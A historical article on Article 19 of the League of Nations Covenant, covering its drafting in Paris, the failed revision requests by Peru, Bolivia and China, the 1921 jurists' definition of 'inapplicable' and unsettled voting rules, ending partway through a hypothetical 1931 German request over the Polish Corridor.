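# Article 19 of the League Covenant and the Failure of Peaceful Treaty Revision

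## The League of Nations, the 1919 settlement and the text of Article 19

Article 19 of the Covenant of the League of Nations was a one-sentence clause that let the League's Assembly advise governments to reconsider treaties. The victors of the First World War founded the League in 1919 to keep the peace, and the Covenant was its constitution. Bolivia, Peru and China each tried to use Article 19, but the Assembly never gave such advice. During the 1930s, Japan, Italy, Germany and Hungary changed the post-war order without using the article, often by force. Historians and lawyers have since argued about how much a better clause would have helped. The debate is relevant to any agreement that fixes terms between states while their relative strength is still changing, including any international limits on advanced artificial intelligence.

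### The settlement of 1919

The war ended in the autumn of 1918 with the defeat of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. France, the British Empire, the United States, Italy and Japan were the principal winners, and their leaders wrote the terms at a conference in Paris. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919. Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary signed separate treaties within a year.

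Germany returned Alsace-Lorraine to France and ceded to the new Polish state a strip of land that cut East Prussia off from the rest of the country. It agreed to pay reparations and to limit its army to 100,000 men. It also gave up its colonies, which the winners administered as "mandates" under the League's supervision. According to the State Department's annotated *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the American, French, British and Italian leaders shared out most of the colonies on 7 May 1919, the day the German delegation received the draft treaty. Hungary lost about two-thirds of its pre-war territory. Austria, now a small German-speaking republic, could not join Germany unless the League's Council agreed.

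Some of the discontented states had been on the winning side. China refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles because three of its articles transferred German rights in Shantung province to Japan. It joined the League through the peace treaty with Austria instead.

In the language of the period, a status quo power was a state that gained from the existing settlement and wanted to keep it; France was the obvious example. A revisionist state wanted the settlement changed, by consent or by force, so the term covered both a government that asked for a conference and one that planned an invasion. "Peaceful change" was the interwar term for altering treaties, borders or other international arrangements without war. Article 19 was the Covenant's main provision for it.

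The League had two political organs, the Assembly and the Council. Every member state had one vote in the Assembly and could send up to three representatives. The smaller Council had permanent seats for the five principal winners and temporary seats for four other members, at first Belgium, Brazil, Spain and Greece. The American seat stayed empty because the United States Senate refused to consent to the treaty. Under Article 5, decisions in either body needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, unless the Covenant expressly provided otherwise.

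The defeated states were not members of the League at first. The Covenant was the first of the fifteen parts of the Treaty of Versailles, which came into force on 10 January 1920. By ratifying the treaty, Germany therefore took on obligations under the Covenant without becoming a member, an arrangement that the State Department's editors call non-reciprocal. The Assembly admitted Austria and Bulgaria in December 1920, Hungary in September 1922, and Germany in September 1926.

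### What Article 19 allowed

Under Article 19, the Assembly could "from time to time advise the reconsideration" by League members of "treaties which have become inapplicable" and the consideration of "international conditions whose continuance ...". The drafters did not define an inapplicable treaty or say who would decide when a treaty had become inapplicable. They set no deadline for governments to respond and no penalty for ignoring the advice. A committee of jurists confirmed in 1921 that the Assembly could not alter a treaty itself.

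The possible meanings of "inapplicable" depend on two old legal doctrines that are in tension. *Pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept") is the principle that treaties bind the states that made them. *Rebus sic stantibus* (roughly "things standing as they do") is the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty.

Suppose an upstream state promises its neighbour a fixed volume of water from a lake every year, for ever. Under *pacta sunt servanda*, it must deliver the water even in years when it would rather not. If an earthquake drains the lake thirty years later, *rebus sic stantibus* would release the upstream state from its promise, because both governments assumed when they signed that the lake would remain. Suppose instead that the lake stays full, but the upstream cities triple in size and their voters come to regard the treaty as robbery,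 extracted after a lost war. The state can still perform the treaty in full, and most jurists would require it to do so.

On a narrow reading of Article 19, a treaty becomes inapplicable only when nobody can apply it any more. A broader reading includes treaties that states could still carry out but that no longer suit the conditions they were meant for. The difference mattered a great deal because the German complaint about the Polish frontier fit the broader reading much better than the narrow one. Border treaties raise a further difficulty because the parties carry out a cession on the day the land changes hands, and arguably nothing is left to apply after that. A state defending its gains could say that such a treaty cannot become inapplicable at all.

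*Rebus sic stantibus* also had a well-known defect. It provided no judge, so a government that wanted to escape a treaty could declare for itself that circumstances had changed. An international assembly might have filled that role, which is perhaps the best argument for the idea behind Article 19. But the drafters did not mention the doctrine, and in the preamble they had members promise "a scrupulous respect for all treaty obligations", which restates the principle of *pacta sunt servanda*. Governments did not write a general rule on changed circumstances into a treaty until the Vienna Convention of 1969.

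Article 19's clause on dangerous international conditions is broader than its clause on inapplicable treaties, since it can apply where no treaty is defective or even exists. But the danger must be to the peace of the world, which is a high threshold. Read literally, the clause was therefore most open to the states most able to start a war. A strong state could cite its own anger as evidence of danger, while a weak state under a harsh treaty threatened nobody's peace but its own.

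Members read the Covenant in French and English, which the Swedish government's papers on accession, *Noter angående Sveriges anslutning till akten om Nationernas förbund*, print in parallel. In the French version of Article 19, the Assembly may "inviter" the members to undertake a "nouvel examen", a fresh examination, of treaties that have become "inapplicables". "Invite" is, if anything, gentler than "advise", but the French directly asks the members to do something, whereas "advise the reconsideration" is vaguer about who must act. The drafters did not use the French word *révision*, though it was available. In both languages the Assembly could ask only for a second look at a treaty, not for a change to it, so governments that looked again and decided to change nothing would have complied in full.

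The same drafters wrote a firmer revision clause in Article 8 of the Covenant, which makes plans for reducing armaments "subject to reconsideration and revision at least every ten years". *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, M. Florence Wilson's article-by-article digest of the conference minutes, traces that sentence to the Japanese delegation. The delegates thus set a timetable for revising arms limits that nobody had yet agreed, but set none for revising the peace treaties.

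Other articles overlapped with Article 19 without replacing it. Article 11 gave each member the "friendly right" to bring to the Assembly or the Council any circumstance that threatened international peace, so a dissatisfied government could always get some sort of hearing. Under Article 13, members recognised disputes over the interpretation of a treaty as generally suitable for arbitration. An arbitrator could decide what a treaty meant, but only Article 19 dealt with whether it should continue to apply.

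Article 19 contains no exception to the general rule of unanimity in Article 5. On the plain text, a state that profited from a treaty could therefore block advice to reconsider it with a single vote. By contrast, Article 15, which dealt with disputes likely to lead to a rupture, excluded the votes of the parties. When the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan in February 1933 over its seizure of Manchuria, Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count under Article 15. Article 5 allowed the Assembly to settle matters of procedure by majority, including the appointment of committees "to investigate particular matters", so a majority could have had a treaty studied. Turning the study into advice would still have required unanimity or a ruling that advice was itself procedural, and whichever state stood to lose was bound to contest such a ruling.

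### Articles 10 and 26

Readers of the Covenant usually compare Article 19 with Article 10, in which the members "undertake to respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and political independence. This duty binds every member, and the Council must advise on how to fulfil it. The text already made clear in 1920 that members had promised to protect existing borders, while a state with a complaint about a border could get a recommendation at most.

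Article 10 protected borders against aggression but did not forbid two states to move a border by agreement. Florence Wilson stressed that the word "external" meant the League could not use the article to put down national movements inside a member state, "but only to prevent forcible annexations from without". A League could guarantee frontiers against armies and still have a working procedure for moving them by consent. President Woodrow Wilson had started from roughly that idea.

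Article 26, on amending the Covenant, differs from both, although it is easy to confuse with Article 19. An amendment took effect once all the members on the Council and a majority of those in the Assembly had ratified it. A dissenting member was not bound by the amendment but had to leave the League. During drafting, the smaller powers, especially Greece, had resisted a British proposal for amendment by simple majority and asked for a three-fourths majority. The drafters added the option of leaving at their last meeting to address constitutional difficulties that the Brazilian and Portuguese delegates had raised.

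The amending procedure in Article 26 worked only in part. Amendments to the articles on League expenses, arbitration and the submission of disputes came into force in 1924, and one on Council elections in 1926, but others that the Assembly had adopted in 1921 never received the ratifications they needed. The procedure also applied only to the Covenant, and not to the other fourteen parts of the treaty, which contained the frontiers, the reparations and the limits on the German army.

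### How the guarantee and the revision clause came apart

Article 19 was weaker than the earliest version of the idea. In the summer of 1918 Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser, drafted a plan for a league in which states guaranteed one another's territory, with qualifying phrases to keep the guarantee from being too rigid. Wilson adopted the idea as the third article of his own plan.

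Wilson's working copy, the *Draft Covenant*, puts guarantee and revision in a single sentence. The powers guarantee each other's independence and territory, "but it is understood between them" that borders may still change on two grounds. The first is that changes in "racial conditions and aspirations" or in social and political relationships require it, under the principle of self-determination. The second is that three-fourths of the Delegates, who represent the member states, judge that the welfare of the peoples concerned demands it. In either case the change must be agreeable to those peoples, and compensation may be due. At the end of the article, the powers accept that peace matters more than "every question of political jurisdiction or boundary".

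That sentence contains much of what Article 19 later lacked. It sets a three-fourths voting rule rather than unanimity, and it requires the consent of the inhabitants but not of the government that would lose the land. It also makes the guarantee conditional, so a state that defied a three-fourths vote would have had a weak claim to military help from its neighbours.

The article was also badly drafted. Robert Lansing, the American Secretary of State, who was at odds with the President for most of the conference, printed it in his memoir, *The Peace Negotiations*. He complained of "involved language" and uncertain meaning, and argued that a guarantee with such conditions "would cause rather than prevent international discord". He had a point, since Wilson did not explain who would carry out a readjustment, or what would happen if the inhabitants wanted one and their government sent troops.

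Lansing's larger objection was to the guarantee, which he thought would oblige the United States to use force, a decision the Constitution left to Congress. On 23 December 1918 he sent Wilson a substitute, a "self-denying covenant" under which each state promised only to respect the others' territory itself, unless an arbitral tribunal or three-fourths of the League's council of members authorised it to act. Wilson never replied to the proposal, which dropped the duty to defend borders but kept a collective power to permit change. On its face, it let a state take territory once it had the votes.

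In January two lawyers close to House, David Hunter Miller and Gordon Auchincloss, reviewed the President's text. Miller was a legal adviser to the American delegation, and Auchincloss was House's son-in-law and secretary. They warned that any guarantee "means war by the guarantor" if an aggressor persisted, and that the clause would destroy the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of western hemisphere affairs. Miller was at least as worried by the provision for readjustment. He thought a standing invitation to redraw borders would keep every minority and every neighbour dissatisfied, and would make agitation for lost territory lawful across eastern Europe. This was the serious argument against easy revision, and the governments that had gained in 1919 kept making it for twenty years.

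The two lawyers proposed a self-denying covenant in almost the same words as Lansing's, but without his exception for a three-fourths vote. Lansing took the resemblance as proof that House had come to agree with him. When he reprinted the two clauses side by side, he replaced the three-fourths vote in his own with an ellipsis.

The British tried another way of linking the two ideas. Lord Robert Cecil, who led their work on the League, finished a draft on 20 January 1919. Under it the League could recommend a change to a guaranteed border, and if the parties refused, the other members no longer had to defend the territory. The holder could keep the territory but would have to defend it without help. This was probably the most workable of the versions that circulated in Paris, since it asked governments only to withhold help and gave a status quo power a reason to negotiate.

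The readjustment clause disappeared within the next fortnight. Miller and his British counterpart, Cecil Hurst, merged the American and British plans into a single text for the Commission on the League of Nations, the conference committee that would write the Covenant, which first met on 3 February. They kept the guarantee but left out everything about readjustment. Wilson disliked the merged text and had his own plan rewritten overnight, but that version also lacked the clause. Lansing later wrote that the President's guarantee passed into the treaty "with comparatively little change". That is true of the duty to defend borders, but the treaty dropped the provision that had made the guarantee conditional and given the Delegates a vote on changing borders.

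Cecil tried to weaken the guarantee by moving to strike out the words "and preserve as against external aggression". This would have left members obliged to respect one another's borders but not to defend them. The Commission refused. The British delegation then proposed a separate article on revision, from which Article 19 developed. Florence Wilson notes that the proposal had no counterpart in the draft the Commission started from, and that the delegates accepted it "with a change of wording proposed by President Wilson".

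That change mattered more than her phrase suggests. In the usual account of the drafting, the British text would have had the Delegates provide for the periodic revision of treaties that had become obsolete. Wilson's substitute gave them the right to advise reconsideration, from time to time, of treaties that had become inapplicable. This replaced a regular procedure for revision with occasional advice to reconsider. It also replaced "obsolete", which can describe a treaty that states could still carry out but should not, with "inapplicable", which is easily read as covering only treaties that states can no longer carry out.

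Article 19 was weaker than Wilson's original article but broader. Wilson's article concerned only territory, whereas Article 19 covered any treaty, including provisions on reparations, disarmament and unequal trading privileges, as well as dangerous international conditions.

The delegates do not seem to have considered Article 19 very important. Florence Wilson's entry on it is three sentences long and mostly records how its number changed from 23 to 25 to 24 and finally to 19. Her account of the choice between Geneva and Brussels as the League's seat is several times longer. The French concentrated on an international force and inspection of armaments, the Japanese on a clause recognising racial equality, and the Americans, after February, on the Monroe Doctrine.

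President Wilson presented the Commission's draft to the full conference on 14 February, with the revision clause as Article 24, and sailed for home the next day. Criticism then arrived from the Senate, neutral governments and private societies. William Howard Taft, the former president, cabled a list of changes that might win over the senators, including an express requirement of unanimity in both the Council and the Body of Delegates, as the Assembly was then called. When the Commission met again in late March, Cecil proposed the unanimity rule that became the first paragraph of Article 5, and the members accepted it with little discussion.

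Writing a unanimity rule into the Covenant was probably the most damaging step for treaty revision, though it does not appear to have been aimed at revision. Taft wanted to reassure senators that foreigners could not outvote the United States. Under the revision article, the rule gave every member, including the treaty's beneficiary, a veto over the advice. Custom might have produced the same result without a written rule, since conferences of sovereign states ordinarily worked by unanimity. But the President had considered other rules. His early plan required the votes of three-fourths of the Delegates to change borders, and the version with an Executive Council required three negative votes there to stop an action.

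The text that the conference adopted on 28 April differs slightly from the February draft. The February draft gave the Delegates "the right" to advise members to reconsider both treaties and dangerous conditions. The April text says that the Assembly "may" give this advice, and in its English version members reconsider treaties but only consider conditions. These differences have little legal significance. By April, the drafters had already dropped the three-fourths vote, the voice of the inhabitants, the conditional guarantee and the periodic review.

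### What the Allies told Germany

On 9 May 1919, two days after receiving the draft treaty, the German delegation handed over its own scheme for a league, in 66 articles. The Allies answered on 22 May that their Covenant was "much more practical" and that they would not discuss the subject until the League existed. A week later the Germans offered to negotiate on the basis of the Covenant if Germany could enter the League with equal rights as soon as the treaty was signed. They would also accept the military limits on that condition, provided the limits were the start of general disarmament.

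The Allies replied on 16 June that they had never intended that Germany or any other power "should be indefinitely excluded from the League". But Germany would first have to pass "a definite test", and its length would depend largely on how the German government behaved. The Allies would look above all for a stable government that meant to keep its obligations, especially those "which arise out of the Treaty of Peace". They also promised to open negotiations for a general reduction in armaments.

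Georges Clemenceau, the French premier and president of the conference, sent the reply with a covering letter that went further on revision than the passages about membership. In it the Allies told the Germans, before they signed, that the treaty created machinery for adjusting international problems by discussion and consent, and that governments could use this machinery to modify the 1919 settlement itself as conditions changed. No clause of the Covenant fits that description better than Article 19. Under Articles 5 and 19, however, "consent" meant the consent of the states that had just gained from the settlement.

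Germany also had to show that it would keep the treaty before it could sit in the body that could advise reconsidering it. That order was defensible, but the conditions of entry were vague enough to prolong the wait. Article 1 required a new member to give "effective guarantees" that it intended to observe its obligations. G. Lowes Dickinson, a British writer who had campaigned for a league during the war, pointed out in *The Future of the Covenant* that the phrase was "quite indefinite" and that existing members had given no guarantee beyond adhering to the Covenant. He called the admission of Germany, Russia, Bulgaria and Turkey the most urgent step towards making the League a reality. He also wanted Germany and Russia on the Council, since they would remain great powers whatever the treaty laid down.

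The German delegates signed twelve days after the Allied reply. More than seven years passed before Germany had a vote in the Assembly.

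## How Bolivia, Peru and China tried to use Article 19

Peru and Bolivia made the first requests under Article 19 while Germany was still outside the League. Both wrote to the Secretariat, the League's permanent staff, on 1 November 1920, two weeks before the first Assembly met. Each government wanted to reopen a treaty it had signed after losing the War of the Pacific, which the two had fought against Chile from 1879. Neither request concerned the settlement of 1919.

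### Peru, Bolivia and the treaties with Chile

Peru made peace in 1883 under the Treaty of Ancón, ceding the nitrate-rich province of Tarapacá to Chile and letting Chile occupy Tacna and Arica, two provinces further north, for ten years. The inhabitants would then vote on which country to belong to. The vote never took place, and in 1920 Chile still held both provinces. Bolivia at first signed only a truce, but in 1904 it gave up its whole coast in a peace treaty. In return, Chile paid £300,000, granted Bolivian trade free transit to the Pacific in perpetuity, and agreed to build a railway from the port of Arica to La Paz.

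Iglesias Segura and Aceituno Silva (2024), in *La Sociedad de Naciones y América Latina*, set out the two requests and Chile's replies point by point. Peru argued that Chile had imposed the 1883 treaty by force, that it had kept Tacna and Arica without a plebiscite while expelling Peruvians, and that the treaty carried an imminent danger of war. Bolivia argued that it had signed the 1904 treaty under pressure, that Chile had not carried out some of its fundamental provisions, that Chilean troops were mobilising on the frontier, and that the treaty had cut Bolivia off from the sea.

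Of these arguments, only the danger of war fitted Article 19, and only if the Assembly believed in it. The drafters had not made coercion a ground for reconsideration, and the Allies had themselves just dictated terms to Germany and its partners. The complaints about non-performance weakened the case for revision, because a government that demands performance of a treaty concedes that the treaty can still be applied. Peru meant to argue for both revision and performance. According to a confidential Chilean memorandum that Alfaro Martínez quotes in *Chile en la Sociedad de las Naciones* (2015), it would ask first for revision and the return of all three provinces, and failing that for the plebiscite.

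Chile answered on 25 and 26 November. Its delegates said that a secret alliance between Peru and Bolivia had dragged Chile into the war, that both neighbours had made peace freely, and that Chile had spent 37 years inviting Peru to hold the plebiscite. They also told Bolivia that it now had better access to the sea than before 1879, when its coast was almost empty and no railway crossed the mountains to connect it with the government. Chile made its most important legal argument in a later exchange over Bolivia. Article 19 covered treaties that had become inapplicable, and Chile said the treaty of 1904 was plainly applicable because both countries had applied it and the few outstanding obligations had not yet fallen due.

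The argument that Article 19 did not cover treaty provisions already carried out had some merit. Wright (1936), in *Article 19 of the League Covenant and the Doctrine "Rebus Sic Stantibus"*, quotes Sir John Fischer Williams, a British international lawyer, who thought that revising a treaty might not extend to "arrangements already executed" under it. But the argument would exempt almost every cession of territory from Article 19's clause on treaties, and cessions caused most of the grievances that the article might have addressed. It was also weaker against Peru than against Bolivia, because the plebiscite, the most contentious provision in the Treaty of Ancón, had not yet been held.

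The Assembly never had to decide on Peru's request. The request arrived after the deadline for new agenda items, so the Peruvian and Chilean delegations only exchanged written statements. Peru withdrew it on 8 December 1920, the day after Chile circulated its reply. Peru reserved the right to try again but never did, and it stopped attending the Assembly for some years. It settled the question of Tacna and Arica directly with Chile in 1929.

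Bolivia also withdrew its request, but asked for a place on the next Assembly's agenda. Paul Hymans of Belgium, the Assembly's president, agreed under its rules of procedure. Chile objected even to this. Its delegates wrote that the League existed to consolidate treaties and had no power to revise them. Hymans replied that listing an item was a purely material act without legal importance and did not prejudge whether the Assembly was competent to deal with the matter.

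Chile, meanwhile, campaigned thoroughly. Alejandro Álvarez, a jurist who advised the foreign ministry, wrote that revision at the request of the loser was "the German thesis". He argued that if Peru wanted a committee to study whether Chile had carried out the Treaty of Ancón, Chile should insist that the committee study every peace treaty, old and new. He expected no country to dare sponsor the request on those terms. He also wrote a book against the revision of peace treaties, which Chile distributed to every delegation.

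Chile's delegates found considerable sympathy. According to Alfaro Martínez, the Chileans agreed to support the French conditions for admitting Germany. One delegate, Manuel Rivas Vicuña, reported home that helping France served Chile's most fundamental interests. Argentina promised to stay out of the dispute, and Brazil promised to act with Chile on South American questions. A Japanese ambassador told the Chileans that he opposed putting Bolivia's request on the agenda.

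The two claimants were also divided. In March 1920 Bolivia's foreign minister had told Peru that his country hoped to acquire Arica, which Peru wanted back. Chile had tried to exploit this division in 1919 by opening talks about a port for Bolivia in the disputed area, but the Bolivian government it was negotiating with fell.

On 7 September 1921 the second Assembly took up the Bolivian item. *Meeting at Geneva*, a report in the *Otago Witness* (1921), a New Zealand newspaper, mentions "dull, lengthy speeches" by the Bolivians. The Chileans repeated that both states had carried out the treaty and hinted that the League had no business in a purely American affair. Peru had promised to support Bolivia but had not turned up. The Assembly postponed the subject, and its new president, the Dutch foreign minister van Karnebeek, proposed that a small committee first decide whether the item could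 go forward.

### The jurists' opinion of 1921

The committee consisted of three jurists: Manuel de Peralta of Costa Rica, A. A. H. Struycken of the Netherlands and Vittorio Scialoja of Italy. They found Bolivia's request inadmissible as submitted because it asked for the revision of a treaty. They held that only the contracting states could modify a treaty, and that under Article 19 the Assembly could only invite members to re-examine one.

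They then defined "inapplicable", which the drafters had left undefined. They wrote that a treaty became inapplicable when conditions had changed so radically since its signature, "materially or morally", that applying it was no longer reasonably possible.

Chile won the case, but the jurists did not adopt its argument, which was in effect that Article 19 did not apply to a treaty the parties had already performed. They asked instead how much the world had changed since the parties signed. Wright reports the view of another American scholar, Chesney Hill, that the jurists' definition confined the article to force majeure, meaning events that make performance impossible. That view is hard to reconcile with the word "morally" in the definition, which seems to allow for changes that leave performance physically possible. The definition probably falls somewhere between the narrow and the broad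 readings of "inapplicable".

The test did exclude one large class of complaints, that a treaty had been harsh from the start, because it covered only changes since signature. Bolivia had lost its coast under the treaty itself, and no later event had made the loss worse in law. Bolivia had a stronger case under the article's other clause, on international conditions that might endanger peace. But the jurists were ruling on the form of the request and did not investigate what Chilean troops were doing on the frontier.

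Under the opinion, Bolivia could still have filed again and asked only for advice. It chose to negotiate instead, because Chile had declared at the same Assembly that it was willing to talk directly. President Alessandri of Chile told the new Bolivian envoy that Bolivia had no right to claim a port, having given up that aspiration in 1904. In November 1921 the envoy replied that he had no instructions to propose anything on the subject. Bolivia reprinted the letters that record this exchange in its *Memorial of the Government of the Plurinational State of Bolivia* (2014), a pleading before the International Court of Justice.

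In September 1922 the Bolivian delegate, Alberto Gutiérrez, told the Assembly that he would not submit a new request. He added that agreement would be difficult without a mediator, perhaps the League. Rivas Vicuña answered that no question could arise from a treaty "completely carried out", and pointed out that Gutiérrez himself had signed it. Agustín Edwards, a Chilean, was president of that year's Assembly.

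In a confidential note of January 1923, Bolivia's foreign ministry told Chile that it had wanted only a recommendation to revise the treaty and the moral support of the nations at Geneva for the negotiations that would follow. That is a fair description of what Article 19 offered. If Bolivia had said this in 1920, the jurists would have needed another reason to reject its request, though the Assembly could still have refused to give the advice.

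### China in 1925 and 1929

China had a grievance against many states. Since the 1840s, foreign powers had obtained treaties that fixed China's customs duties and exempted their nationals from its courts. Under this exemption, called extraterritoriality, a foreigner accused of a crime in Shanghai usually stood trial before a consul or judge of his own country. Chinese governments called these agreements the unequal treaties.

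China's principal delegate asked the 1925 Assembly to have the treaties that gave foreign states privileges in China reconsidered. He submitted a resolution, which was reworded repeatedly before it passed on 22 September. In the final version, the Assembly noted with interest his suggestion that members might consider the international conditions of China in the spirit of the Covenant. It welcomed a conference that the interested states were about to hold in China, and hoped for a satisfactory solution. The text did not mention Article 19 or even treaties, and it left the matter to a conference where the states that held the privileges would be parties.

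China soon claimed the right to end its 1865 treaty with Belgium. Only Belgium could invoke the treaty's revision clause. Belgium went to the Permanent Court of International Justice and relied on Article 19. Its lawyers said that the Covenant now provided a procedure for treaties that had become inapplicable. As Wright explains, they inferred that no state could cancel a treaty unilaterally because conditions had changed, at least until it had tried that procedure. France later made the same argument in a dispute with Switzerland over customs zones.

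The argument was legally reasonable, since *rebus sic stantibus* had never had a judge to decide when it applied. But it had the odd practical effect of turning a procedure that had never changed a treaty into a reason a state could not escape one by itself. Whether that was fair depended on whether the procedure worked.

In September 1929 China asked the Assembly to appoint a committee to report on the best methods of making Article 19 effective. The delegate's report in the New Zealand Government's *The League of Nations* (1930) gives the Chinese motion in full. In it, China described Article 19 as one of the most essential articles of the Covenant and observed that the Assembly had not acted on it once in ten years. China politely attributed this to a lack of "the necessary assistance and advice", and did not name a treaty or accuse anyone in the motion.

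The Assembly sent China's proposal to its First Committee, which dealt with legal questions. Scialoja, one of the three jurists of 1921, chaired the committee that year. The speakers agreed that a right to claim revision existed. The British delegate called the provision necessary but placed it among the "long period" developments of the League. The Belgian delegate thought a special committee unnecessary because the Assembly had discussed the question in 1921. He proposed simply affirming that any state could bring a treaty before the Assembly, which would decide each time whether Article 19 applied. Germany and Hungary supported China, arguing that Article 19 was the necessary complement to Article 10.

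A subcommittee needed numerous meetings to produce an acceptable text. The resolution that the Assembly adopted allowed any member, "on its own responsibility", to bring a case for advice under Article 19, provided that it drafted the application in terms that conformed to the article. The subcommittee's chairman explained that the quoted phrase was meant to emphasise the applicant's grave responsibility, and that the drafting condition required the applicant to give its reasons for thinking that the case came within Article 19.

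China had gained something, because after 1929 no state could easily object to putting a properly drafted application on the agenda, as Chile had objected to Bolivia's request in 1920. But China did not get the committee that its motion was meant to secure. The Assembly did not define "inapplicable", set out a method of investigation, rule on how members would vote or specify any consequence for a government that ignored its advice.

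Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, allies in the Little Entente who all held former Hungarian territory, declared that they accepted the text only because it did not go beyond Article 19. Several South American delegations said the same. The Chilean delegate added that only a complete change of circumstances could justify an application. In 1920 Chile had argued that the fact that a treaty had been carried out was enough to defeat a request, so it had now moved some way towards the jurists' test.

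China did not follow up the resolution with an application about any particular treaty. It went on negotiating with the treaty powers outside the Assembly.

### Three appeals and no formal demand

The Secretariat later summarized this history in a handbook for the general public, first issued in 1935. In the revised edition, the League of Nations (1938) counted three appeals to Article 19, by Bolivia and Peru in 1920 and by China in 1929. It stated that the Assembly had never applied the article and that no member had "formally demanded" that it be set in motion.

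The last claim is defensible in a narrow legal sense, even though Bolivia cited Article 19 in a written request, obtained a place on the agenda and argued its case before the Assembly. The jurists had ruled that Bolivia's request was not a valid application for advice. Peru withdrew its request before anyone could rule on it, and China asked in 1929 for a study of the article, not for its use. No member ever put to a vote a proposal that the Assembly advise members to reconsider a named treaty.

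The handbook is less reliable on details. It omits the Chinese appeal of 1925, perhaps because that year's resolution avoided mentioning the article. It also connects Bolivia's appeal with Tacna and Arica, although Bolivia had complained about the treaty of 1904 and the coast further south. A reader of the handbook would therefore take the Bolivian and Peruvian requests for one dispute, which Chile and Peru had since settled, although Bolivia's complaint had made no progress since 1920.

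### What a request had to get through

The cases show that to change a treaty through Article 19, a government had to get its complaint onto the agenda, establish that it met the article's wording, win a vote in the Assembly, and then persuade the other parties to act on advice that did not bind them.

Getting a request onto the Assembly's agenda was the easiest part of using Article 19. Peru failed at this step because it was late, and Bolivia because it asked for the wrong thing. A competent foreign ministry could avoid both mistakes, and after 1929 it could also rely on an Assembly resolution.

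Proving that a treaty was inapplicable was harder, partly because lawyers disagreed about the nature of the test. In *The Problem of Revision in International Law*, Kunz (1939) notes that some, including the British jurist Arnold McNair, equated Article 19 with *rebus sic stantibus*. Kunz himself disagreed, as did Fischer Williams, Hersch Lauterpacht and several others. A main reason was that a treaty lapses if *rebus sic stantibus* applies, whereas a treaty under reconsideration stays in force until the parties agree on a new one.

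If Article 19 merely restated the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, the Assembly could act only on a fundamental change of circumstances, which is roughly what the jurists of 1921 had required. If the two were separate, it could in principle give advice on grounds of policy. Wright leaned towards the second view. He accepted that the article pointed in the same direction as the doctrine, but denied that the Assembly had to be guided by the doctrine when it gave advice. Kunz notes that German writers distinguished a treaty that a state cannot perform from one that it cannot reasonably be expected to perform.

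A claimant could avoid the word "inapplicable" by relying on dangerous international conditions instead. This would also have met Chile's argument about executed treaties, since a frontier can be a dangerous condition long after the parties have carried out the treaty that drew it. But the claimant then had to persuade the Assembly that peace was at risk, preferably without admitting that it was causing the risk itself.

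The next step was a vote, and the law on voting was unsettled. If the general rule of unanimity applied in full, Chile alone could have defeated Bolivia's request, and any one of the treaty powers could have defeated China's.

The first of two ways around this was to keep the unanimity rule but not count the votes of the parties to the dispute. The Permanent Court had accepted such a rule in 1925, in an advisory opinion Wright cites on the frontier between Turkey and British-controlled Iraq. The Court said that the Council had to be unanimous, but that the votes of the two interested governments did not count because nobody should be judge in his own cause. Defenders of a treaty could reply that Britain and Turkey had agreed to send their dispute to the Council, while Chile had made no such agreement.

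David Hunter Miller, one of the Covenant's drafters, doubted whether "advice" under Article 19 was a "decision" under Article 5, which required unanimity. If it was not, a majority might have been enough.

Nobody resolved whether the votes of interested states counted under Article 19. The voting rule in Article 11 was just as obscure. A League commission of jurists met in June 1935 to consider action under that article against treaty breaches, but its members could not agree whether it required unanimity. Two scholars who had studied the Council's handling of the Manchurian crisis under Article 11 also disagreed. Malcolm Davis thought the proceedings tended to support leaving out the parties' votes, while W. W. Willoughby thought they supported absolute unanimity. In 1934 Wright and a colleague reported unofficial proposals to amend the Covenant so that interested states would have no vote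 under Article 19. Reformers would probably not have proposed this if they had been sure that the Covenant already excluded those votes.

The strict rule still seems the most likely outcome, since a ruling against the threatened state would have needed willing allies. But the veto was less certain than is often suggested. The Assembly had respectable legal arguments for giving advice over the objection of one interested member, but it was never determined enough to try them.

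A successful vote would have produced only advice. In the 1929 debate, the First Committee stressed that the parties would decide what action to take, if any. The New Zealand Government report concludes that the most a claimant could hope for was the moral support of an Assembly decision that it had "made out a good case for revision". The Peruvian delegate tried to give the advice more force by suggesting that refusing it would amount to a threat of war and so trigger the Covenant's procedures for settling disputes. The Belgian delegate replied at once that nobody could compel a state to submit the revision of a treaty to arbitration.

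Finally, the parties had to consent to a new treaty. Kunz thought the missing element was legislation. He described international law as "primarily static" and cited a series of jurists who held that revision was a task for a legislator, not a judge. Lauterpacht set the strictest standard: peaceful change would be an effective legal institution only when states had a duty to accept changes decreed by a competent international body. Article 19 fell far short of that. It is more fairly judged as organised persuasion, but that needs a body willing to persuade, and the record on this is also poor.

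### A hypothetical case: Germany and the Polish Corridor in 1931

A hypothetical case shows how these obstacles would have combined. Germany never filed a request over its eastern frontier, mainly because it expected to lose. Suppose that in the summer of 1931 it had asked the Assembly to advise reconsideration of the clauses of the Treaty of Versailles that gave Poland the Corridor, the strip of land between East Prussia and the rest of Germany.

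Germany had been a member for five years and had able lawyers. They would have filed on time, asked for advice rather than territory, and quoted the 1929 resolution. The request would have gone onto the agenda, no doubt after Polish protests.

Germany would first have had trouble showing that the frontier terms had become "inapplicable". Poland would have argued, as Chile had, that the cession was complete and nothing remained to apply. Even under the jurists' more flexible test, Germany had to show radical change since 1919, but its real complaint was that the frontier had been wrong from the first day. The changes since then mostly helped Poland, which had built a new port at Gdynia, while many Germans had left the Corridor.

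Germany would therefore have relied on the clause about dangerous conditions. It could have pointed to years of friction over minorities, the railway traffic to East Prussia and the Free City of Danzig. Poland would have asked who was threatening the peace. Germany could not decently have answered that it might attack, because it had signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy.

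If the Assembly had nevertheless reached a vote, the result would have depended on the rule:

| Voting rule | Who could block the advice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity under Article 5 | Any member present, including Poland | Poland votes no and the request fails |
| Unanimity without the votes of Germany and Poland | Any other member present | France or a member of the Little Entente votes no and the request fails |
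| Majority, on Miller's view of "advice" | No single member | Uncertain, but probably a defeat |

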